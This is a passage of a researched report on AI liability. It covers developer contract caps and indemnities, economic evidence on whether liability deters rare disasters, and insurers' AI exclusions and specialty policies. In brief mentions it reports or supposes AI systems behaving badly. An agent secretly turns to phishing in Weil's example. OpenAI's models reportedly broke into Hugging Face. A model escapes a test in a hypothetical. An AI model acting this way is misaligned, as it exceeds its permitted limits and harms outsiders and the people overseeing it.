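An indemnity can still shift the cost of damages awarded to an outsider from the developer to its customer. Suppose a hospital builds a triage tool on OpenAI's model, the tool misses a heart attack, and the patient's family wins $5 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required the hospital to cover claims related to its own application or to the model's output, with no cap on what it owed. Anthropic's narrower business terms require customers to cover claims about their inputs or prohibited uses, except to the extent that Anthropic's own misconduct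 or lawbreaking gave rise to the claim. California courts also tend not to apply a general indemnity to harm caused by the protected company's own active negligence, unless the clause clearly covers it.

A customer's promise to cover the developer's losses is worth only what the customer can pay. A hospital might be able to pay $5 million, but it couldn't pay $10 billion, so the developer would still bear most of a very large award. The customer may also lack insurance for the loss.

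OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for supervising its agents and for what the agents do on their behalf. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that many businesses still use agents under contracts written for passive software, and often bear the risk of what the agents do. In Weil's example of an agent that secretly turns to phishing, a term like OpenAI's could leave an innocent user without a claim against the developer. To hold the user liable, the phishing victims would still have to prove that the user had done something wrong.

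Warnings to users can occasionally defeat an outsider's claim. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. That reasoning relies on defamation law, where liability depends partly on how readers understand the words, so it would not help a developer whose model had caused a physical injury.

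### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law for their contracts with American customers. A California statute voids contract terms that excuse a party's own fraud or willful injury to others. In April 2025, the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*, a dispute over barbecue sauce manufacturing, that the statute applies to caps on damages as well as complete releases. In 2007, the same court refused to enforce a release that covered gross negligence (an extreme departure from ordinary care) after a girl drowned at a camp run by the city of Santa Barbara.

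California courts refuse to enforce releases from liability for ordinary negligence in services that the public depends on, such as hospital care, but a chatbot does not obviously qualify. British law is clearer. A business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other exclusions in its standard terms must be reasonable toward business customers and fair to consumers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive likewise voids contract terms that limit an injured person's claim under it.

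Minors can usually cancel their contracts, although courts disagree about whether they can avoid an arbitration clause after using the service. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, while Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. In September 2025 a Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration over harm to her son. She testified that the company relied on a contract that he had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100.

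### Following a loss down the chain

Many people who use a frontier model do so by buying a product that another company has built on it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a statement on how English law deals with losses in such supply chains. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating these losses, with negligence law applying where there is no contract. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons warns that suppliers may pass frontier developers' disclaimers on to their own customers.

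Suppose a software firm builds a dosing tool on a frontier model and sells it to an English pharmacy chain. The model makes an error, the pharmacist carelessly relies on it, and a patient suffers £3 million of harm. The patient has signed nothing that limits the claim, so the pharmacy pays in full. It then claims from the software firm, whose contract caps its liability at £200,000. The software firm claims from the developer, which owes it at most one year's fees, £50,000.

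| Company | Pays | Recovers | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | £3,000,000 | £200,000 | £2,800,000 |
| Software firm | £200,000 | £50,000 | £150,000 |
| Developer | £50,000 | £0 | £50,000 |

The developer bears less than 2% of the loss. The pharmacy could argue that the £200,000 cap is unreasonable. Under English law, it could also seek a contribution from the developer, even though the two have no contract, if the developer would itself have been liable to the patient. But the pharmacy's own contract may make that claim harder to win. EM Law (2026) describes clauses in which customers accept sole responsibility for verifying the model's output.

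Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to prevent harm.

### Whether the caps are reasonable

Software companies have long used contracts to limit their liability. Hyperdimensional points out that the contracts for almost all modern software disclaim all liability. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) reports that vendors also argue that open-ended liability is hard to reconcile with their prices.

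This argument is stronger for some losses than for others. If each customer paying $120,000 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $40 million in a year, full cover would cost the developer an average of $4,000 per customer, or about 3% of the fee. That is affordable, but customers who use the model to draft memos would be paying for those who let it run a factory. It makes sense for customers to bear the risk of how they use the model, because they know what they will use it for and can have someone check the output. It makes much less sense for them to bear the risk of a hidden fault in the model, which only the developer has any chance of finding.

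Customers have little leverage over these terms because there are few frontier developers and their liability caps are similar. But the copyright promises suggest that developers can compete on liability when business customers care enough about a risk. Microsoft, Adobe, OpenAI and Google had already made such promises when Anthropic followed near the end of 2023, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Developers may have avoided competing on liability for ordinary errors because those losses are harder to predict. Large customers may also negotiate better terms than the published ones, and Morgan Lewis reports growing pressure on broad disclaimers where AI performs important business functions. Small firms that accept the standard terms online can't negotiate.

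### When the victims are customers

These contract terms would make little difference in most of the catastrophes people fear from AI, because most of the victims would have no contract with the developer. Suppose an attack on a power grid causes $1 billion of physical harm, of which $20 million falls on the developer's own customers. Even if the caps eliminated the customers' claims, the developer would still be exposed to claims for the other $980 million.

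Contract terms matter far more if one model fails at thousands of businesses at once. Ordinary software failed in a similar way in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which might let it recover more than the cap.

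When each customer can recover at most a year's fees, the most a developer can owe its business customers is about a year's revenue from them. A developer that earns $50 billion a year from businesses would owe them at most about $50 billion for a failure that cost them $1 trillion, unless they could prove something worse than ordinary negligence. It would probably owe much less, because many of them would have lost mainly profits. Businesses further down the supply chain would have no contract with the developer and so no cap, but most of them would have only economic losses, which they usually can't recover under negligence law.

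## Evidence on whether liability prevents rare disasters

Economists test whether liability makes people more careful by finding cases where a court or legislature suddenly changed who had to pay for harm, then comparing the people affected with similar people who weren't. They have studied drivers, hospitals, gas stations, factories and oil companies this way. Frontier AI developers have not yet gone through a comparable change, so the evidence has to come from other industries, most of which cause harm far more often.

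### Car crashes and hospital injuries

Car crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, which gives researchers plenty of data. In the 1970s, 16 states adopted no-fault laws, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries and victims can sue the other driver only in more serious cases. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) compared states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that limiting lawsuits raised deaths by about 6%, which would mean that the threat of a lawsuit makes drivers more careful. But the estimate shrank and lost statistical significance when they looked only at the years close to each law's adoption. Earlier studies disagreed on whether no-fault laws raised deaths, lowered them or made no difference. In a review on the legal website Jotwell, a scholar counts nearly a dozen attempts to answer the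 question and calls the evidence mixed.

Cohen and Dehejia also studied laws that made insurance compulsory. These laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%, and the newly insured seem to have driven less carefully. The researchers estimated that deaths rose by 2% for each percentage point fall in the uninsured share. On that estimate, the laws should have raised deaths by about 5%, but a direct comparison of deaths with and without the laws found no clear change. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law. Another possible explanation is that the 2% estimate is too high. *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, also links insurance to more deaths, which were higher where states required drivers to carry more cover.

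Researchers usually test whether liability makes hospitals safer by studying caps on damages for pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied five states that adopted such caps (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) and found that preventable injuries to patients became more common. They found no detectable change in deaths, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a review of more than 100 pieces of evidence. Courtemanche and Garuccio, who had funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association, conclude that caps generally don't harm patients. Most of the studies behind that conclusion found no effect in either direction, and they acknowledge that such a result can mean the data were too imprecise. Most people who die in hospital die of their illness, so a few extra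 deaths from carelessness would be harder to detect than a change in the specific, preventable injuries that Zabinski and Black counted.

### Leaks, pollution and blowouts

Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required gas stations to show that they can pay to clean up leaks from their underground tanks. Michigan first subsidized this through a state fund, then closed the fund, and owners had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimate that the switch cut leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saving more than $400 million, or roughly $130,000 a leak. Because private insurers priced risk, owners had a financial reason to replace leak-prone tanks before they failed. The study compares private insurance with a state fund that did not price risk, so it doesn't show that insured owners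 take more care than uninsured ones.

Insurers probably did better with tanks than with cars because they can check a tank's age and construction but rarely see how someone drives. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) adds that fines after a leak work poorly on small firms, which can escape them by going bankrupt.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, by Alberini and Austin, compares states that made polluters strictly liable with states that didn't, and finds that strict liability reduced the number and severity of toxic releases from factories. The result depends on a statistical correction for the possibility that states with worse pollution are more likely to adopt strict liability.

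Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, make a cleaner comparison. The Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs, but only in some regions, because courts elsewhere already protected them. Akey and Appel could therefore compare plants that had the same parent and used the same chemicals but were in different regions. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the newly protected regions released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They did not produce more goods, but they made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes.

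This is the best evidence that liability affects large companies, since the effect was especially strong for plants with publicly traded parent companies. But the researchers measured routine pollution, which plants report themselves, and a plant that pollutes less isn't necessarily less likely to explode. The toxic sites on the government's priority list cost an average of $43 million to clean up, less than half the $100 million above which Trout counts an accident as catastrophic.

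The rarest harm in these studies is the blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post bonds, through which an outside company guaranteed their cleanup costs. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the law using its staggered introduction. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual license, in a month the state had assigned, so for a year some producers had bonds while otherwise similar ones did not.

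In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, against 7% of the largest fifth. Departing firms abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts fell by 69%, or by 51% when measured against Louisiana, which had no such law. Boomhower could count blowouts only for the whole state, so the data don't show whether the newly bonded firms were responsible for the drop.

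These results provide little evidence about rich companies, because four-fifths of the producers had annual revenue below about $1 million. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that violations by large drillers barely changed. Large drillers could already pay for the damage they caused, so the law added little to what they stood to lose, and the small change doesn't mean they ignore liability. *Risky business* also attributes part of the improvement to the worst operators leaving and larger, more law-abiding firms taking over their production.

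Liability can be counterproductive when insurance isn't required. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that large damages and long delays encourage companies to hand hazardous tasks to separate firms. They linked changes in liability to an increase in small companies entering risky industries between 1967 and 1980. Alberini and Austin are less sure that the number of small firms grew, but think small firms may have specialized in riskier processes.

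Recent evidence from oil and gas supports Ringleb and Wiggins. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a 2026 working paper by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that owners often sell wells that earn little, which tend to go to companies with lower revenue. The wells produce about as much as before, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Wells that are sold may differ from those that aren't, so the sale may not explain all of the difference in plugging.

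### Why the evidence runs out

Before the Texas law, the state had about one blowout a year for every ten active drilling rigs. That is rare compared with car crashes, but researchers can still collect dozens of cases, whereas the disasters people fear from AI may never have happened.

Suppose a new law halves the chance of a disaster at the firms it covers. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, a researcher would need to study enough firms to expect about 50 disasters among those not covered and 25 among those covered. The table shows how many firms that would take over ten years.

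| Yearly chance of a disaster at a firm outside the law | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50 |
| 1% | 500 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 |

There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. Even if each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, nobody could measure a liability law's effect by counting catastrophes, because there would be too few cases to study until the harm was already enormous.

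Long delays make it harder to measure whether liability prevents disasters. Love Canal, the toxic landfill in New York that led Congress to pass the Superfund cleanup law in 1980, took 21 years to clean up. Over such a period, companies merge or close and governments change many other rules, especially after a disaster, when they often tighten regulation and liability together. It is then hard to tell which of the two worked.

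### Why managers may ignore a remote loss

A company may survive for decades, but the people who run it usually leave much sooner. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before it happens. Money saved by skipping precautions raises that year's profits. The company would still have to pay for the disaster, but the manager may have collected several bonuses by then.

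Akey and Appel found some evidence that executive pay contributed to the increase in pollution after *Bestfoods*. The increase came mainly from companies whose executives gained when the share price became more volatile. Executives with stock options gain from volatility because they profit from a large rise in the share price but can't lose more than the options' value in a large fall.

Sometimes a company neglects a harm because it has calculated that doing so is profitable. Akey and Appel cite a 2017 study by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, who used internal documents to examine why DuPont had released a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. DuPont knew it might have to pay, but Shapira and Zingales calculated that polluting was still profitable if the company thought its chance of getting caught was below 19%. A higher chance of detection might have changed that decision, but better foresight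 would not have.

Other people treat a small enough chance as zero. In the 1970s Howard Kunreuther, who later worked on both fuel-tank studies, surveyed Americans in places prone to floods and earthquakes. Many had not bought insurance, even though the government heavily subsidized flood cover. Laboratory experiments suggest that not everyone ignores small risks. When researchers in the 1990s asked people to bid for insurance against a 1% chance of a loss, many bid nothing, but others bid several times what the cover was worth.

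How people learn about a risk also affects whether they take it. In a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. About a third of those who were told the odds gambled, compared with about seven in ten of those who had to learn the odds by sampling outcomes, partly because many of them had rarely or never seen the large loss. A developer that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe is in much the same position as the people who sampled.

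Findings from laboratory studies of students may not apply to executives, and large companies employ people to think about unlikely losses. Insurance could also help, because managers would have to pay a premium every year, even if the loss it covers is remote. But this depends on the insurer taking the remote loss seriously, and the insurer may have no more experience of it than the developer.

### Deepwater Horizon

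On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. BP's well beneath it leaked for 87 days. BP was the kind of defendant that liability is supposed to make careful, because it had made a profit of about $17 billion the year before and federal law made it strictly liable.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 also capped some liability. The company responsible for an offshore spill had to pay the full cost of cleaning up, but only up to $75 million for other damage, such as lost income and harm to natural resources. The cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules, and it did not limit fines. BP waived the cap. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent, and in 2015 the company agreed to pay the federal government, five states and local governments about $20.8 billion. By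 early 2018, BP estimated its total bill at about $65 billion, more than 800 times the cap.

None of this got BP to take some cheap precautions. Before the explosion, BP sent home contractors who were on hand to test the cement meant to seal the well. Congressional investigators found that the test would have cost about $128,000 and taken up to 12 hours. The rig cost around $1 million a day, so the total would have been roughly $630,000. For a company facing a $65 billion loss, the test was worth paying for if it lowered the chance of a blowout by just one in 100,000. It might not have revealed the problem, but it didn't need to be very reliable to be worth the money.

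The cap is a weak explanation for BP's decision, because BP had no good reason to expect to lose only $75 million in a blowout. Cleanup costs and fines were not capped, a safety violation would remove the cap, and a blowout would also destroy a valuable well. If BP had expected to lose only $75 million, the test would have been worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a blowout by almost a full percentage point.

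More likely, the people making the decisions were not thinking about a $65 billion loss at all. The well was about six weeks late and $58 million over budget. BP used six devices to center the pipe in the hole, although its contractor's modeling called for 21, and one engineer wrote in an email that they would "probably be fine". The presidential commission on the disaster found that many of the decisions that raised the risk also saved the companies time and money. It also found that the crew of another rig with the same owner had narrowly avoided a similar blowout four months earlier, but that the lessons never reached the Deepwater Horizon.

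BP had even had its own expensive warning. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and the company set aside more than $1 billion for the victims. Tony Hayward promised to focus on safety when he became chief executive in 2007. He lost his job after the 2010 spill but kept a pension of about £600,000 a year. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter, but nobody went to prison.

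One disaster can't show that liability fails in general, because nobody hears about the disasters it prevents. In 2006 ExxonMobil abandoned Blackbeard, a very deep well in the Gulf of Mexico, after spending roughly $200 million on it, because it thought drilling deeper was too dangerous. Exxon was subject to the same law as BP, and had paid billions of dollars after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. A much smaller company later took over Blackbeard and drilled deeper without a blowout, so Exxon may have been too cautious, or the smaller company may have been lucky.

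### What carries over to AI

The evidence is most encouraging for the frequent, smaller harms that AI causes, such as fraud by an AI agent or a security flaw in generated code. Developers and insurers will see many of these, so they can learn which precautions work. Compulsory insurance could still make developers less careful, as it may have done with drivers. An insurer can fairly easily verify that a developer tested a model before release, but would find it much harder to judge whether staff took a worrying result seriously.

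The Texas rule is a useful precedent for regulating small AI developers. Requiring coverage would probably drive some of them out of business and move their work to richer firms, whereas liability alone might shift work from richer firms to small ones. But a driller needs a well, which the state can inspect, while someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it almost anywhere. A similar rule for AI would therefore work best on companies that train models or sell access to them, and worst on people who modify a published model.

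The evidence is weakest for the case that matters most, a very rare disaster caused by a rich developer. *Bestfoods* suggests that such companies respond to liability, but Deepwater Horizon suggests that they may not respond enough even when the potential damages are enormous. If staff under pressure to meet a deadline never consider the worst outcome, doubling the damages for it will do little. Frontier developers have some advantages over BP. Founders still run several of them and own large stakes, so they may care about losses many years away, and some often talk about catastrophe. But the team deciding whether to delay a release by a week may not give catastrophe the same weight.

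The most useful new study would measure precautions instead of waiting for catastrophes. If a court ruled that developers were liable for harm done with models whose weights they had published, but left the law on hosted models unchanged, researchers could compare how the same company handled each kind of model before and after the ruling. They could measure how long it tested the models, how often it delayed a release, and how many serious faults it missed. This would follow Akey and Appel's method of comparing plants with the same parent company. Even a dozen developers might release enough models to show a large effect.

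Researchers would also need evidence that these precautions make disasters less likely. They could look first at offshore drilling. Countries set different limits on what oil companies must pay for a spill, and the same companies drill in many of them. Minor losses of well control happen much more often than disasters like Deepwater Horizon. If a company had fewer of these minor losses in a country after it raised its limit, but not in countries that kept theirs the same, that would be evidence that liability makes a solvent company safer. For AI, researchers could use the incident reports that developers must now file in California in the same way, if the state let them see the reports.

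## What insurers exclude and what they now sell

When chatbots spread through offices in 2023, few commercial insurance policies mentioned AI. A general liability policy, which most businesses buy, covers claims that the business caused harm such as injury, property damage or defamation, usually regardless of what tools it was using. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that ordinary policies absorbed AI losses through what insurers call silent cover, because nothing in them excluded such losses.

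Silent cover pays victims but does little to encourage care, because the insurer hasn't asked about the risk. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A hospital that tests its triage software thoroughly therefore pays the same premium as one that doesn't, and Shavell expects moral hazard in that situation. A July 2026 industry report estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. One of the companies behind that estimate, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells an alternative to silent cover.

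### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. It drafted three optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could attach to general liability policies from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
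- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers the business's products and finished work.

An insurer that attached CG 40 47 to a frontier developer's policy would exclude most of what makes the developer's business dangerous. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”. That definition seems to include agents built on language models, but CSIS reports that ISO confirmed on July 10, 2026 that it was drafting separate exclusions for agentic AI. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

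The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans, that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could remove a defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. Plaintiffs who want an insurer to pay them will try to avoid mentioning it, but they can't easily do that in a lawsuit about an AI system.

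### Filing an exclusion and using it

American insurers usually file new policy wording with state regulators before they use it. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that filed AI exclusions in 2026. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state filing records by July 31, of which 2,369 were in force. Each record is for one state, so one insurer's form can account for dozens of them, and the total doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

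Regulators have rarely objected. The technology news site The Information reported in April that they had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) cites a company that tracks filings, which found that regulators had approved only 41% but rejected less than 1%. The rest were presumably undecided, which would mean that regulators approved at least 97% of the filings they decided.

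An approved exclusion may go unused. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer can save for its riskiest customers. AIG has secured the option to exclude generative AI but says it has no current plans to do so. Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Competition may discourage some insurers from using them, since it is hard to sell a policy that excludes software the customer uses every day. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain them.

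About 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed early in 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a business has used up its ordinary cover. Insurers are therefore preparing to remove generative AI cover first from the policies a business would most need to pay a very large claim.

### How one claim turns on three words

Suppose a builder with a $5 million general liability policy asks a chatbot how much weight a balcony can bear. The chatbot's answer is too high, the balcony collapses, and injured guests sue for $3 million. The insurer would ordinarily pay for the builder's lawyers and any settlement, but it can refuse if the policy includes the AI exclusion CG 40 47 and the injuries arose out of generative AI.

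Now suppose the builder also used bolts that were too short, and the balcony would have held if either the chatbot's figure or the bolts had been right. The builder blames the bolts, because the policy covers injuries caused by bad workmanship, while the insurer blames the chatbot. The phrase "arising out of" favors the insurer, because many courts read it as requiring only a loose causal connection. In 2004, for example, the Texas Supreme Court explained that the phrase applies if the injury would not have happened without the excluded cause, whereas "due to" requires a more direct link. The builder can reply that courts read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer that wrote them.

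Some insurers try to avoid this argument with broader wording. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026), an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone, quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the policyholder. The table shows the likely results for the builder.

| What happened | No exclusion | "Arising out of" | "In any way involving" |
|---|---|---|---|
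| The chatbot's figure alone caused the collapse | Insurer pays | Insurer refuses | Insurer refuses |
| The figure and the bolts together caused it | Insurer pays | Insurer probably refuses | Insurer refuses |
| The chatbot only drafted the builder's quote | Insurer pays | Insurer probably pays | Insurer may refuse |
| The guests wrongly allege that the builder used a chatbot | Insurer pays | Insurer probably pays | Insurer may refuse |

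As of July, courts had not decided a leading case on how to interpret the AI exclusions. Verisk's description of CG 40 47 doesn't specify whose AI has to be involved for the exclusion to apply, which matters a great deal for catastrophes. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's equipment and injured patients sued the hospital, its insurer might argue that the exclusion applied even though the hospital had never used AI.

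### The Meta ruling

An insurer may be able to refuse a claim even without an AI exclusion. In February 2026 a Delaware court ruled that Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of lawsuits over harm to users of its social media platforms. This duty to pay for the policyholder's lawyers is usually broader than the duty to pay damages. General liability policies cover accidents, and the court, applying California law, held that Meta's intentional design and operation of its platforms was not an accident, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026). The ruling extends to claims of negligence and could free more than 20 insurers from the duty to defend, according to Reed Smith's *Insurance coverage fallout in the wake of social media addiction ruling*. Meta appealed in June, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media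 Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) reports.

Harm from a chatbot that its developer designed to keep users talking would be very close to Meta's case, while harm from a model that escapes from a test would be much easier to call an accident. In cases between these two, evidence that a developer knew a model was dangerous and released it anyway would help plaintiffs win damages, but also help the insurer argue that the harm was no accident.

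### Policies that name AI

A smaller group of insurers sells affirmative cover, which explicitly includes AI losses. The details below come from CSIS and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). CSIS says specialty AI policies top out at $25 million to $50 million per customer, so the table gives $50 million as the ceiling for the two products without a limit of their own.

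| Product and launch | What triggers payment | Who can buy it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure (2018) | A model performs worse than an agreed measure | Companies that guarantee their AI's performance to customers | Set for each guarantee |
| AXA XL's endorsement (October 2024) | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, or breach of the EU's AI Act | Cyber policyholders that develop or deploy their own generative models | Part of the cyber policy |
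| Armilla (April 2025) | Hallucinations, other model errors, underperformance or regulatory violations | Businesses that build or use AI | $25 million |
| AIUC (July 2025) | An agent's failures, such as hallucination, copyright infringement or leaked data | Companies certified against its AIUC-1 standard | $50 million |
| Testudo (January 2026) | A claim over generative AI made while the policy is in force | Medium and large businesses that use generative AI | At most $50 million |
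| CFC (June 2026) | AI losses within the scope of the underlying policy | Buyers of seven of its product lines | At most $50 million |

aiSure is the oldest and the most narrowly defined. Suppose a software company guarantees that its tool will catch 95% of fraudulent mortgage applications, and it catches only 90%. The company owes its customers whatever it promised them, and Munich Re covers that payment. Munich Re can test the tool beforehand and measure the shortfall afterwards, so it can price the risk. But the policy backs a promise about performance, so it isn't a substitute for cover against injuries to outsiders.

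AXA XL excludes businesses that rely on someone else's model, such as ChatGPT. CSIS thinks these customers are the most likely to need cover, but they are harder to insure because neither they nor the insurer can inspect the model. AIUC requires customers to undergo outside evaluations every quarter. Testudo's policy may not cover harm that takes years to discover if the customer has since let the policy lapse, a limitation common in professional insurance.

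British and Chinese insurers seem more willing than American ones to name AI as a covered risk. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers are replacing policy wording that doesn't mention AI with wording that explicitly covers it, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions. In March 2026 China's government told its insurers to develop products for AI and other priority technologies. A state-controlled insurer there already covers some copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content.

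### Counting what the market covers

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market in May 2026. They listed 55 AI threats, from hallucination to deepfake fraud, and 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people judged, mainly from public material, how each item treated each threat. They found a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 52.7% were affirmative cover, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were exclusions.

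Leung and colleagues say they measured what insurers advertise, and that a study of the actual contracts would find much less affirmative cover, so the result doesn't mean that insurers cover half of AI risk. The result also depends on the choice of items. More than half were AI products, and a policy that a few companies have bought counts as much as an exclusion that any American insurer using ISO's forms can adopt. The study also counted ISO's exclusions as removing cover for only three threats, because it included only threats plainly named in the wording.

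The same researchers later compared the coverage map with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model's performance declines as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, but only three products covered it. Drift may cause losses that companies never report, but insurers seem to have first covered the risks they can measure.

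### Whether insurers are retreating

CSIS argues that insurers have become the main regulators of AI in American business and are "regulating by withdrawal". It cites the exclusion filings, the low limits on specialty policies, and a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance research group. The table compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate policy, and about 80% of the 112 combinations are exclusions. That figure has the opposite bias to the one in the Leung study, because it includes combinations that no one expects to be covered, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. A business with the right mix of policies could therefore have much more protection than the percentage suggests. The table also shows that product and general liability policies were still available for injuries and property damage caused by AI defects.

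CSIS thinks the most fundamental problem is that insurers can't see how their customers use AI, and recommends licensing independent bodies to verify it. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London market also found that insurers collect little information about customers' use of AI. But Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the licensing proposal, sponsored CSIS's research, which is a reason to be careful with CSIS's suggestion that insurance could halt the AI revolution. That suggestion also assumes that insurers will widely use the exclusions they have filed.

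The insurance law scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that policies that don't mention AI already cover AI liability, and expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to $16.6 billion a year in the United States. They also want courts to treat different kinds of AI liability separately, so that trouble insuring one kind doesn't affect how courts handle the others.

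Abraham and Sharkey's first argument has weakened since they posted the essay in November 2025, because insurers have gained the right to remove much of that silent cover. Their second is stronger, because exclusions also came before most of the growth in cyber insurance. Insurers that exclude AI create customers for those that cover it. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, so even if AI insurance develops the same way, businesses could be short of cover for a long time. For everyday losses, Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about where the market will end up, and CSIS is right that some businesses will have gaps before then. The policies businesses renew in 2027 will be better evidence than the filings.

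### What would pay after a catastrophe

None of the six affirmative products would cover more than a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. A $50 million policy would cover 5% of a $1 billion loss (the property-damage threshold in California's law) and 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. Most of the triggers concern bad output, leaked data and regulatory violations, so they are also a poor fit for mass deaths or a ruined power grid. If one faulty model caused losses at thousands of businesses, some could claim on their own policies, but Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined loss.

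Older general liability and excess policies are the most likely to pay, if they still don't mention AI. They cover deaths and property damage, and a large company can buy several layers of them. The insurer could still argue that the developer's conduct was not accidental. If a foreign government was behind an attack, the insurer might also rely on a war exclusion, and insurers are rewriting those exclusions to apply to cyberattacks. Most of these policies last a year, so insurers could add an AI exclusion at the next renewal after a serious near-miss.

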